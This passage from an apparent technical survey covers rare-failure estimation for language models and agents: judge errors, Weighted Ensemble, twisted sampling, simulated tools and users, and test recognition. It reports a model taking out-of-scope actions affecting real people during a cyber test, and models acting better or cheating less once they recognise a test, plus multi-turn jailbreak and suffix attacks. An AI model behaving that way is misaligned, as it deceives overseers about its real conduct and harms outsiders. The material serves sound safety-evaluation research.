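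Both methods need access to the model's internals, since steering changes its activations and training changes its weights. Weighting the answers requires only the original model's probability for each token of a given text. A developer could offer outside testers a service that returns these probabilities without releasing the model. The testers could then write answers with any proposal whose own probabilities they know, perhaps an open-weight model that divides text into the same tokens. Angell and colleagues suggest looking for proposals that need only this kind of access, but nobody has yet shown that a proposal built without the original model's weights would stay close enough to that model. For reasoning models, the service would also have to score the hidden reasoning. Safety filters that run outside the model don't affect how answers are weighted, so testers can pass each sampled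 answer through the filter and count a failure only if the answer gets through.

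## Recognising a failure and measuring progress towards it

Vehicle testers can use one measurement both to define a failure and to rank the runs that ended safely. The smallest gap between two cars during a run is zero if they crash, and otherwise its size shows how close they came to crashing. A simulator can compute this gap exactly. Some tests of language models also use a single measurement for both purposes, by choosing failures defined by a quantity. Eshra and colleagues used the length of a response, and Parulekar and Liu used the logit of a single token.

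Harm from an AI system's answers has no direct numerical measure comparable to the distance between two vehicles. Testers therefore need a judge to decide whether a finished answer is a failure, and a progress score to rank unfinished or harmless answers by how close they seem to failure. Both are usually trained models or depend on one. Errors in the judge change the probability that the test measures, whereas errors in the progress score often only waste computation, although in some methods they also distort the estimate.

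### How judge errors swamp a small probability

Suppose that a fraction p of a model's answers are harmful. The judge catches some share of them, its true-positive rate (TPR), and wrongly flags some share of the harmless answers, its false-positive rate (FPR). The fraction of all answers that it flags is then

apparent rate = p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR

If p = 10⁻⁶, the TPR is 0.9 and the FPR is 10⁻⁴, then the first term is 9 × 10⁻⁷ and the second is almost exactly 10⁻⁴. The apparent rate is therefore about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the true rate. More than 99% of the flags are false alarms, even though the judge correctly clears 9,999 of every 10,000 harmless answers.

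| False-positive rate | Apparent rate when p = 10⁻⁶ and TPR = 0.9 | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 100% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 47% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.9% |
| 10⁻² | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 0.009% |

Missing one harmful answer in ten lowers the estimate by only 10%, which hardly matters when the aim is to find the order of magnitude. False alarms matter far more, and they also hide improvement. At a false-positive rate of 10⁻⁴, making the model ten times safer would lower the apparent rate of harmful answers by less than 1%.

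A tester who knew both error rates could solve the equation for p:

p = (apparent rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

But the FPR would have to be known very precisely. If the tester measured it as 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ when it was really 1.00 × 10⁻⁴, the corrected estimate would be zero. Measuring it to within 1% takes about 10,000 false alarms, which requires about 100 million answers that someone has confirmed are harmless. Even showing that the FPR is below one in a million, at 95% confidence, would take about three million harmless answers without a false alarm. A benchmark with 5,000 harmless answers can show only that the FPR is below about six in 10,000.

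Large sampling experiments give some indirect evidence about real judges. When Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 answers from Olmo-3-7B to each of 313 harmful requests, their judge flagged none of the answers to 82% of the requests. If false alarms were equally likely for every request, an FPR above about two in 100,000 would have left fewer requests without a flag. That limit is much better than one in 10,000, but it does not show that the judge could measure a probability of one in a million. It also applies mainly to refusals, which are easy to recognise as harmless. Chemistry lessons and crime novels are harder to classify and much more common in ordinary traffic.

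### Checking flagged answers by hand

People can remove false alarms by reading the answers the judge flagged. With the error rates in the example, a tester would sample about 111 million answers, the judge would flag some 11,200, and a reader would confirm about 100 as failures. The reader also needs to be very accurate, because wrongly confirming 1% of the false alarms would add 111 to that count and double the estimate.

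Importance sampling leaves far fewer flagged answers to read, but each false alarm can distort the estimate more. In the earlier example of a model that complies once in 10,000 tries, the altered copy complied half the time, and each complying answer had a weight of 0.0002. A refusal from the copy has a weight of about 2, because the original refuses about twice as often. One false alarm on a refusal therefore counts as much as 10,000 real failures, and in a test of 500 samples it would raise the estimate from 6 × 10⁻⁵ to about 4 × 10⁻³. At an FPR of 10⁻⁴, this would happen in about one test in 40. Such a test has only about 150 flagged answers, so someone can read them all, starting with those with the largest weights.

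Reading the flagged answers doesn't reveal the failures the judge missed. In the example, one answer in ten million is harmful and unflagged, which is too rare to find by reading a random sample. The hand-checked figure estimates p · TPR, which is lower than p by an unknown factor if the TPR is unknown. Testers can measure the TPR on harmful answers they have already collected, but the result may not apply to kinds of harm missing from that collection.

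### Failures that nobody can stage or list

Testers cannot let an agent cause a real blackout to find out whether the judge recognises one, so they have to judge an earlier step, such as a command that would have shut down a substation or a set of working instructions for an attack. The test therefore estimates the probability of that step. Whether harm follows also depends on who acts on the instructions and what other safeguards are in place, which the test does not measure.

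Other failures are missing from the judge's instructions because nobody has thought of them. In the deployment forecasts by Williams and colleagues, the judge looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Its TPR for a twenty-first kind could be close to zero, and the apparent rate would then be low however often the model misbehaved in that way. A developer could tell the judge to flag anything that might cause serious harm, but this would produce more false alarms, the more damaging error when p is small. Crash detection avoids this trade-off because the simulator can check whether two cars occupy the same space, even if no engineer considered what caused the crash.

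### Why the ideal progress score contains the answer

The ideal progress score, ψ(x₁ … x_t), is the probability that an answer beginning with these t tokens will end in failure if the model continues as usual. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) applies such scores to a different type of language model and also describes the ideal as an exact probability over all continuations.

Before the model has written anything, t is zero and ψ is the probability that the whole answer will fail. That is the query risk, the number the tester wants. Anyone who could compute the ideal score would evaluate it once, on an empty answer, and have no need to sample. It would also supply the perfect proposal, which multiplies the model's probability for each token by the ratio of ψ after the token to ψ before it:

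q(x_t) = m(x_t) · ψ(x₁ … x_t) / ψ(x₁ … x_{t−1})

Every answer drawn this way fails, and because the ratios cancel from one token to the next, its importance weight is the query risk.

Computing ψ exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes the ideal score as generally intractable, so researchers have to design an approximation by hand or train one.

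With text, ψ can jump in a single step, and approximating ψ more accurately does not prevent this. In the example of the model that complies once in 10,000 tries, 60% of the complying answers are harmful, so ψ starts at 6 × 10⁻⁵. If the first word settles whether the model complies, ψ jumps to 0.6 after "Sure" and falls almost to zero after "Sorry". The distance between two cars on a collision course shrinks gradually, but there is no text halfway between those two openings, so a method that draws every token from the original model can reach "Sure" only by chance.

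Splitting works much better when a failure develops in stages. Suppose a failure with a probability of 10⁻⁶ requires six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance of happening. About 5,400 independent runs at each stage would give an error of 10%, whereas naive Monte Carlo would need 100 million runs.

### Weighted Ensemble

Weighted Ensemble is a relative of splitting that dates from 1996, when researchers used it to simulate how proteins bind to each other. Liu and colleagues, at Tulane University, adapted it to language models in October 2026. For a fixed prompt, it works as follows:

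1. Start with N empty answers, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Have the original model extend every answer by a fixed number of tokens. The weights stay the same.
3. Sort the unfinished answers into bins by their progress score.
4. Give each occupied bin about the same number of answers. A sparse bin gains copies, which is a split, and a crowded bin loses some, which is a merge. Within a bin, the program draws answers in proportion to their weights, then divides the bin's total weight equally among those it drew.
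5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the answers are complete, then add up the weights of the failures.

Suppose 100 answers have a weight of 0.01 each, and four of them are in a promising bin. After step 4, this bin and the other one hold 50 answers each. Each promising answer now has a weight of 0.0008, and each of the others has a weight of 0.0192. If five of the promising answers end in failure and none of the others do, the estimate is 5 × 0.0008 = 0.004.

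The estimate is unbiased because the original model writes all the text and step 4 preserves the expected weight of every answer, however the program chooses the bins. Suppose an answer has weight w and is in a bin with total weight W and room for n answers. It receives n · w/W copies on average, each with weight W/n, so the expected total weight of its copies is w. A bad progress score, even a random one, therefore increases the variance of the estimate but does not bias it.

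That effect can be large. Liu and colleagues had a very small model, TinyStories-33M, continue a children's story about an old cabinet. They counted a continuation as a failure if a toxicity classifier scored it above a threshold, which happened about 12 times in a million. The table compares several progress scores over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each. The naive Monte Carlo row is calculated from the failure probability. A gain of 2 means that naive Monte Carlo would need twice as many samples for the same precision.

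| Progress score | Runs that found no failure | Gain over naive Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| None (naive Monte Carlo) | 84% | 1 |
| Random | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Classifier's score for the unfinished story | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Activations in layer 3, then classifier's score | 8.8% | 1.01 |
| Activations in layer 3 and the last layer, then classifier's score | 5.9% | 2.02 |
| Activations in layer 4, then classifier's score | 2.9% | 2.16 |

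Early in a story, the classifier's score is a poor guide to how the story will end because it measures how toxic the text already is. Liu and colleagues therefore first group stories with similar activations, then switch to the classifier's score at the eighth checkpoint. The grouping needs no labelled failures, since a standard clustering program only has to find activations that are close together. Using scores in the later stages does require a judge that gives graded ones.

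The best version almost always found toxic stories, but it only halved the number of samples needed. Its estimates varied from run to run by 1.6 times the true probability, probably because many of the toxic stories in a run were continuations of a few shared openings. Effective sample size did not reflect this variation. It was 752 for the best version, which would imply an error of about 4% if the samples were independent. The random score had the highest effective sample size in the comparison, at 4,085.

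Results on a modern model, Llama-3.1-8B, were no clearer. Liu and colleagues averaged five runs of 1,024 samples, and the version with activations was off by 14% for disinformation, 16% for hate and harassment, and 26% for illegal goods. Averages of five naive runs would typically have been off by about 9%, 7% and 28%. These failures occurred in 0.25% to 3.8% of answers, so a rare-event method had little room to improve on naive sampling.

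Weighted Ensemble may work poorly for refusals. Liu and colleagues derive a formula for its variance. In the example with "Sure" and "Sorry", that formula gives a maximum gain of 1.7, even with perfect bins, because nothing precedes the decisive word for the method to sort. The altered copy in the same example reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of about 7,000 because it made the decisive word itself more common.

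Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes after sampling. In the earlier test with a lowered toxicity threshold, the steered copy's estimate was 58% too low, while the estimates from Weighted Ensemble with activations were within about 2% of the reference. In Weighted Ensemble the original model writes all the text, so stories that nobody was looking for still appear with the correct weights.

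Testers without access to activations could use the judge's score throughout, or use a separate model that represents the meaning of text to group unfinished answers. Either choice would keep the estimate unbiased, but Liu and colleagues leave the design of good scores for closed models to future work.

### Learning the score

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo uses a trained approximation of ψ, called a twist. The twist makes promising tokens more likely, as in importance sampling, and also determines which unfinished answers to copy and which to drop. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), by Stephen Zhao and colleagues, introduced a way to learn twists for language models when only the finished text can be scored. If ψ̂ is the twist and q the proposal, each new token gives an answer the weight

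m(x_t)/q(x_t) × ψ̂(x₁ … x_t)/ψ̂(x₁ … x_{t−1})

After each step, the program copies answers with large weights and drops those with small ones. At the last step, the judge's verdict replaces the twist. The estimate is the product of the average weights from each step. The twist's errors cancel on average in this product, so a bad twist increases the variance but doesn't bias the estimate, as long as it never assigns zero to an answer that could still fail.

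Training a good twist is difficult for the same reason that estimation is. Fan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Foresight* that twists usually learn from ordinary simulations, which contain almost no successes when the event is rare. They solve this for systems such as small molecules by starting in the rare state and letting the system relax. Played in reverse, these simulations are examples of how the system reaches that state. This works only for processes that are statistically the same in both directions of time. A language model writes forwards, so testers cannot start with a harmful ending and have the model produce the text before it with the right probabilities.

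Twisted sequential Monte Carlo has done poorly in comparisons. On the cabinet story, 45% of its samples were toxic, but its estimates varied by 3.5 times the true probability, compared with 2.4 times for naive Monte Carlo. For illegal goods on Llama-3.1-8B, it found no failures in five runs. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, a variant was on average 0.87 times as efficient as naive Monte Carlo on short events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶. In both cases, the researchers were comparing it with their own methods and may have spent less effort tuning it.

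Zhao and colleagues also propose checking an estimate by bounding the logarithm of the true probability from below and above. The logarithm of an unbiased estimate is too low on average, so its average is a lower bound. They add an upper bound, and the estimate is reliable if the two bounds are close. But computing the upper bound requires an exact sample from the target distribution. Here that means a real failure drawn with the right probability, which testers do not have when they are looking for a failure that nobody has seen.

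In August 2026, four of the five Weighted Ensemble researchers proposed an adaptive multilevel version of twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which Liu and colleagues class with the methods that construct or learn a proposal. Rising thresholds are a natural response to the shortage of training examples, because answers that pass a mild threshold are common enough to train a first twist, which can help find answers that pass the next one. This again requires a judge that gives graded scores. Adapting the twist on the same samples that produce the estimate can introduce a small bias, which testers can avoid by freezing the twist and drawing fresh samples. The Weighted Ensemble experiments used the 2024 version for comparison, so they did not test whether the extra levels help.

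### Rewriting one answer repeatedly

The random walk in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* needs neither a trained score nor labelled failures. Dorman and colleagues start with one complete answer x and a score φ(x), and repeat three steps:

1. Cut the answer at a random point.
2. Have the original model write a new ending.
3. Accept the new version x′ with probability min(1, exp(−λ(φ(x′) − φ(x)))), and otherwise keep the old one.

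The setting λ controls how strongly the walk favours extreme scores. The original model generates each new ending, so its token probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule and a tester needs only the text. Dorman and colleagues ran walks at many values of λ, then combined them with ordinary samples to recover the probability of each score under the original model.

Dorman and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a language model trained on simple children's stories. They scored its texts with the automated readability index, which estimates reading age from letters per word and words per sentence. According to the summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, eight million generations were enough to study texts that the model would produce about once in a hundred trillion samples. Nobody can check estimates directly at that level. In the far tails, some estimates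 changed by nearly their own size when the walks were twice as long, and the researchers conclude only that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude.

Many of the texts with the highest scores consisted of repeated syllables rather than difficult prose. The formula counted each string of syllables, such as the character name "Trurururu", as one very long word. A search for extreme values of a safety judge's score could fail in the same way, by finding text that confuses the judge instead of text that is harmful.

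In theory, the walk converges to the right probabilities with any score if it runs long enough. If the score is bad, however, a walk of limited length may never reach the failures, which biases the estimate. Longer walks reduce both this bias and the variance, whereas running more walks in parallel reduces only the variance. Walks strongly biased towards extreme texts often got stuck on one, because almost any new ending was less extreme. Dorman and colleagues suggest letting walks with different values of λ exchange texts, or having a model trained to produce extreme scores write the new endings, but they tested neither.

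The opening of an answer is especially hard for the walk to change. In a 100-token answer, only about 5% of cuts come early enough to change the fifth token, and each of those discards nearly everything that made the answer extreme. For refusals, the first few words matter most, and these are the words the walk is least able to change. This may also help explain why the walk found none of the rarer events when Yang and colleagues tested it.

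A judge that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" cannot serve as φ, because the walk depends on detecting small improvements. For safety tests, Dorman and colleagues suggest using a graded score instead, such as the number of words that often appear in unsafe text.

### Learning from labelled failures

The methods so far use whatever score is available. *SCARCE*, by Yingjie Wang and colleagues, builds one from examples already labelled as failures or as harmless. A formula, which they call a ruler, measures how close a new case's activations are to those of the known failures. Subset simulation then raises the threshold on this measure in stages.

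For language models, Wang and colleagues took the activations from the judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B. The model under test was Llama-3.1-8B, and another model attacked it for up to 20 turns by rewording harmful requests. Because no ruler separates successful attacks perfectly, subset simulation estimates the probability of a substitute event A, in which the ruler's value exceeds a threshold. A correction then converts this into the probability of failure:

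P(failure) = P(A) × P(failure | A) / P(A | failure)

The two conditional probabilities are the ruler's precision (the share of cases above the threshold that are failures) and its recall (the share of failures that are above the threshold). The formula is exact, but precision divided by recall equals P(failure)/P(A), so measuring both on the population of interest would already reveal P(failure). The correction saves work only if testers can measure the ratio where failures are common and apply it where they are rare. Wang and colleagues say this is valid when harmless cases lie far below the threshold.

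A poor measure of progress towards failure biases the estimate. One measure, the distance from the centre of the known failures, gave estimates of about 0.7 times the reference probability, whether the sample size was 20,000 or 500,000. Another had been the most accurate in an earlier experiment on misread handwritten digits, but its average error on attacks was about 4,000%. The cause, as with judges, is that harmless cases far outnumber attacks. If one user in a thousand is an attacker, harmless cases need to cross the threshold only a thousandth as often as attacks do to double the estimate.

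The best ruler used the direction in which the activations varied most. Its estimates were within 2.6% of the reference probabilities on average, though those probabilities were uncertain by about 28%. Wang and colleagues calculated the reference probabilities instead of counting rare failures. They measured how often attacks succeeded, which was between 5% and 25% of the time, and multiplied this by an assumed share of attackers, from one in ten down to one in a thousand. They assumed that other users contributed almost nothing to the failure rate. With one attacker per thousand users and a success rate of 7.6%, the failure rate is 7.6 × 10⁻⁵. A judge with an FPR of 10⁻⁴ on everyone else's conversations would more than double the measured rate.

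The digit experiment had a more direct reference, from a million naive runs per image. The learned rulers gave an average failure probability of about 4.0 × 10⁻³, which agreed with the reference, while subset simulation with a conventional score gave 9.6 × 10⁻³. But the learned rulers used 660,000 to 715,000 runs per image, so they saved only about a third of the computation.

Wang and colleagues also prove that, if the estimate for each stage is not too high on average, the running estimate is at most 20 times the true probability at every stage, with 95% confidence. This restricts overestimates but doesn't give an upper limit on the true probability, which a developer would need before releasing a model.

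The correction did not carry over to a second type of attack, which adds a computer-generated string of characters to the request. With the precision and recall measured on the first type, the estimate was 42% too low. After Wang and colleagues measured both again on the new attacks, it was 3% too high. The second measurement required labelled examples of the new attack succeeding, which testers have only once they know about the attack.

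## Simulated roads and simulated workplaces

Even a perfect judge can classify only what a system does during a test, and the system may behave differently in real use if the test does not closely resemble it. Vehicle engineers call the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real one the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this gap can mislead testers. If the simulator is milder than the road, failures that would happen in traffic do not appear, which gives testers false confidence. A harsher simulator produces false alarms, so engineers spend time on faults that exist only in the simulator.

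### What makes a driving simulator credible

The best reason to trust a driving simulator is that cars obey known physics. Engineers can measure a car's mass, tyres and brakes, put the values into equations, and calculate how the car would behave in an emergency stop that nobody has recorded. The equations apply to rare manoeuvres as well as common ones, as crash estimation requires. Engineers have no such equations for how cameras perform in heavy rain or what other drivers decide to do, so they rely on data for both.

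Engineers can use recorded drives to partly check a simulation. They feed a recording from a real camera to the driving software and compare its reactions with its reactions to a simulated version of the same scene. But the recording doesn't change with the software's actions. If the software brakes where the original driver did not, the rest of the recording shows the road from positions the car would not have been in. Replay therefore tests perception well but can't show reliably how the software would handle a whole drive.

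Engineers can also run the same software in the simulator and in a real car. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), a study of simulated rain, describes an earlier comparison by Daza and colleagues. They had one planning and control system follow a path in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and on a real road. They then correlated the steering angles, distances from the path, sideways accelerations and jerks (how abruptly the acceleration changed) from the two settings. High correlations are encouraging, but they don't establish that the values match in size. If the simulated car always turned its wheels half as far as the real one, the steering correlation would still be perfect.

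Validation is common in this field but usually narrow. Lambertenghi and colleagues examined 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the reality gap, and 94% reported some validation or measurement. Only 61, about a quarter, reported more than one of four kinds of evidence: what the sensors perceive, how the driving software behaves, how the vehicle moves, and safety outcomes. More realistic images may not make the simulator's pass and fail results match those on the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues also cite experiments in which failures found in simulation only partly recurred on a physical vehicle, and others in which two simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system.

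When engineers distrust part of a simulator, they can often replace it with its real counterpart. They can connect the car's actual control computer to the simulator, or drive a real car among virtual traffic, as Feng and colleagues did on their test tracks. Agent testers can similarly choose between a real and a simulated version of each tool and each person their agent deals with.

### Sandboxes and imitated tools

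An agent reads files, sends messages and changes databases, and a test has to provide the responses to these actions. The most faithful option is a sandbox, an isolated computer that runs the real software. A real database handles an unusual delete command by the same rules as an ordinary one, so a sandbox is the closest counterpart to the known physics in a driving simulator. But testers have to fill the sandbox with believable files and messages, and they can't install a copy of a bank or an airline.

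ToolEmu, from 2024, avoids this work by having GPT-4 imitate the tools: when the agent issues a command, GPT-4 writes what the tool might have returned. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), ToolEmu covers 311 tools and takes about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours for real sandboxes. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures it found to be real risks and the rest to be false alarms. The review could not show how many real failures the imitation had hidden.

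Imitations of software tools improve when they draw on records of how the real tools behave. *MCP-Persona* (2026) tested code that imitates 14 tools from Lark, an office software suite. The researchers took 50 recorded interactions, half of them successful, recreated the state of the system before each one, and compared the imitation's response with the recorded one. On two measures of text similarity, code based on the tools' observed behaviour scored about three times as high as an imitation based on documentation alone. The documentation-based imitation tended to return generic error messages where the real server gave specific codes.

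*Firefly* (2026) replays recorded tool responses. If the agent's request means the same as a recorded one, the simulator returns the recorded result. If it differs in a minor detail, a language model adapts the recorded results, and if it differs in meaning, the simulator returns an error. In tests, 78.9% of the responses were byte-for-byte identical to real outputs. This is impressive for ordinary work, but a rare failure may begin with a request that no agent has made before, and Firefly would return an error whatever the real tool would have done.

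Long tasks are harder to simulate because each of the simulator's responses has to be consistent with everything the agent has already changed. *EnvSimBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that simulate environments, cites earlier research in which models predicted a program's results less accurately as the number of linked updates grew.

The most extensive attempt so far is OpenAI's. Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees, had GPT-5.5 redo the final turn of each, and used GPT-5.4 to imitate the tools. They gave the imitator four aids:

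1. the original session, so that it could return the recorded result when the new model issued the same command;
2. a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands;
3. a searchable database of past tool calls and their results;
4. read-only access to network services.

Another program based on GPT-5.4 then saw the real ending and the simulated one and had to pick the real one. Without the four aids, it chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. The researchers had tuned the imitator and this program against each other over eight rounds, so the result is not simply due to a weak judge. But the comparison only measures whether a session looks real, so an imitator could pass it and still return a dangerous response a tenth as often as it really occurs.

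### Simulated users

Many agents also deal with people, and testers usually have a language model play those people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared these simulated users with real people. They recruited 451 participants for 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a standard benchmark in which an agent changes flight bookings or handles returns for a shop. Each participant played a customer with a given goal and constraints. In the same tasks, 31 language models also played the customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

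The simulated customers wrote longer and more polite messages than people did. The table shows the differences for GPT-4o.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% |

People also tended to reveal information gradually and to complain when something went wrong, whereas simulated customers often gave every detail at once and responded to problems by quietly trying another approach. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for the agent. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, so the most favourable simulator understated the failure rate by about 40%.

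An error of that size would hardly matter for estimating the order of magnitude of a failure probability. But these failures were common, and the error could be much larger for a rare one. For example, an agent might make an unauthorised payment only after a customer has threatened legal action three times. If simulated customers never make repeated threats, the estimated probability of that failure is zero. The people in the study may also have been gentler than real customers, since none of them had lost a booking.

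More capable models do not always imitate customers better. Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, task outcomes and ratings of the agent into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, ahead of newer models such as GPT-5.1 at 73.5. In a small trial on 50 tasks, instructions based on the study's findings made some of GPT-5-mini's behaviours more human but reduced its index from 70.9 to 64.6.

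Zhou and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulated users and having people repeat a smaller set of the tasks. This is sensible for success rates near 64%, but a few hundred conversations with people can't confirm a failure probability of one in a million.

### Why the environment needs no formula

Agents are easier to test than vehicles in one respect. Vehicle testers need a formula for the traffic because they alter it, but agent testers can leave the environment unchanged and alter the agent, as Angell and colleagues altered models that write a single answer.

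Take a rollout in which the agent performs action a₁, the environment returns response o₁, and the agent performs action a₂. Let m be the original agent's probabilities, q the altered copy's, and e the environment's. The importance weight is

w = [m(a₁) · e(o₁ | a₁) · m(a₂ | a₁, o₁)] / [q(a₁) · e(o₁ | a₁) · q(a₂ | a₁, o₁)]

The environment's probability appears once above the line and once below it, so it cancels:

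w = m(a₁)/q(a₁) × m(a₂ | a₁, o₁)/q(a₂ | a₁, o₁)

The same happens at every step of a longer rollout.

Suppose an agent is asked to clear old files from a company's server. It causes a disaster if it lists every folder instead of only its own, the list includes the live customer database, and it then deletes everything on the list without checking.

| Step | Original agent | Altered copy |
|---|---|---|
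| Agent lists every folder | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| List includes the customer database | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Agent deletes everything without checking | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| All three | 10⁻⁵ | 0.025 |

In 4,000 rollouts, the copy will cause about 100 disasters. Each has a weight of 0.01/0.5 × 0.005/0.25, or 0.0004, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0004/4,000 = 10⁻⁵, with a relative error of about 10%. Naive Monte Carlo would need about ten million rollouts for the same precision. The calculation does not use the figure of 0.2, so the tester does not need to know it, as long as the environment produces such lists as often as it normally does.

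Each action consists of many tokens, and each token multiplies the weight by another factor, so unequal weights are a bigger problem in long rollouts than in long answers.

The cancellation also requires the environment to respond to the copy exactly as it would to the original after the same history, and to start afresh for each rollout. If one rollout deletes the database, testers must restore it before the next. For splitting, testers must also save the environment's state partway through a rollout and continue from that point several times. They can do this with a virtual machine, but a person can't repeat the second half of a conversation as if it were new. Testers can therefore use human participants for importance sampling, with a new one for every rollout, but they need simulated users for splitting.

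Some tests have effects outside the simulation that restarting cannot undo. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

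Altering the agent makes only the agent's part of a failure more common. If the customer database appeared in one list in 10,000 instead of one in five, the altered copy would cause a disaster only about once in 80,000 rollouts, and the tester would have to alter the environment too. The environment's probabilities would then no longer cancel when the tester calculated the weights. ToolEmu has a mode that alters the environment but does not weight the results. According to *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), its adversarial emulator constructs situations that make the agent more likely to fail. The resulting failure rate does not measure the probability of failure under ordinary conditions. If an open-weight model imitated the tools, testers could calculate the probability of each imitated response under both the ordinary and the adversarial instructions, and use the ratio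 as a weight. This would give them the probability of failure with the ordinary imitation, which may still differ from the probability with the real tools.

### Accuracy where failures happen

No weighting can correct an environment that is wrong in itself. Let S be the failure probability in the simulator and R the one in reality. The standard measure of the difference between two distributions of rollouts is the total variation distance D, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of rollouts. Failures are one such set, so

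|R − S| ≤ D

Without more information about the failures, no better guarantee is possible, because the simulator could be wrong about exactly the rollouts that fail. Suppose a test gives S = 10⁻⁶ and D is 0.001, which would make the simulator extraordinarily good. The real probability of failure could still be anything from zero to about one in a thousand. To show by sampling that D is below 10⁻⁶, testers would need more than a million real rollouts, enough to start counting failures directly.

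Small errors also accumulate over a rollout. If each of 50 simulated tool responses has an independent 1% chance of differing from the real one, about 40% of rollouts contain at least one difference.

Most differences are harmless, though, and a simulator that is crude in many ways can still give a good estimate. If every failing rollout is between half and twice as common in the simulator as in reality, S is within a factor of two of R, however inaccurate the simulator is elsewhere. It is more worrying when a simulator is accurate for most rollouts but not for the failing ones. In the file-clearing example, suppose the simulated server includes the customer database in 2% of full lists instead of 20%. The original agent asks for a full list only once in a hundred rollouts, so D is 0.0018. A comparison of ordinary rollouts would show almost no difference, yet the estimate would be 10⁻⁶, ten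 times too low.

Importance sampling helps here because it gives testers a set of failing rollouts to check. They can issue the same commands to an isolated copy of the real software and see whether it responds as the simulator did, much as engineers can re-create a simulated crash on a track. This identifies failures that occur only in the simulator, but it misses failures that the simulator cannot produce, such as one that depends on an error message its makers never recorded.

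### Tests that the model recognises

A language model may recognise a test and behave better as a result. The test then does not measure how the model behaves in real use, even if every simulated tool and user is accurate. A driving simulator can be inaccurate, but the car does not detect the simulation and drive more carefully.

Suppose a model recognises a share d of tests and never fails in those. If recognition does not depend on the situation, the test measures

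(1 − d) · p

where p is the failure probability when the model suspects nothing. If the model recognises 90% of tests, the estimate is ten times too low. If it recognises all of them, the estimate is zero however many samples the testers draw. Importance sampling does not help. An altered copy may produce the failure, but its weight depends on how likely the original model is to fail in the same test, and recognition has already reduced that probability.

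Testers who knew d could divide the measured failure rate by 1 − d, but this correction is very sensitive to d when d is high. The correction factor is 100 when d = 0.99 and 1,000 when d = 0.999. Recognition probably also depends on the situation, because an unguarded password beside a strong motive to steal it looks more contrived than a request to fix a spreadsheet. A model might recognise half of all tests but 999 in 1,000 of those in which it would otherwise fail. Testers who used the overall recognition rate would then multiply the failure rate by two when they should multiply it by 1,000.

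Many models can recognise tests when someone asks them to. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from 13 benchmarks and 333 from real chats and coding sessions for *EvalDetectBench*. They showed each transcript to 12 models and asked each model up to five questions, such as whether the exchange served a real need. For each model, they scored a transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test. In a random pair of one test and one real transcript, the test scored higher 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best.

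These figures describe what models can do when asked, but a model may not consider the question during a task. Li and colleagues therefore treat the figures as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition. That limit holds only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

Newer measurements cover the task itself. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used interpretability tools to read the model's internal states during automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript. In 43% of transcripts, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The company does not report how the choices changed, or by how much, as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The 43% can't be used as d in the formula, because some of those choices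 may have made a failure more likely or had no effect on its likelihood.

A small experiment on a closely related model did measure the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting dishonest shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of rollouts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. If real use resembled the first condition and a safety test the second, the test would understate Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five. The experiment used one artificial task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

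In earlier work, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, also directly changed a model's awareness of being tested. According to the summary in *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers suppressed the model's reasoning about being in a test, and decreased when they added such reasoning.

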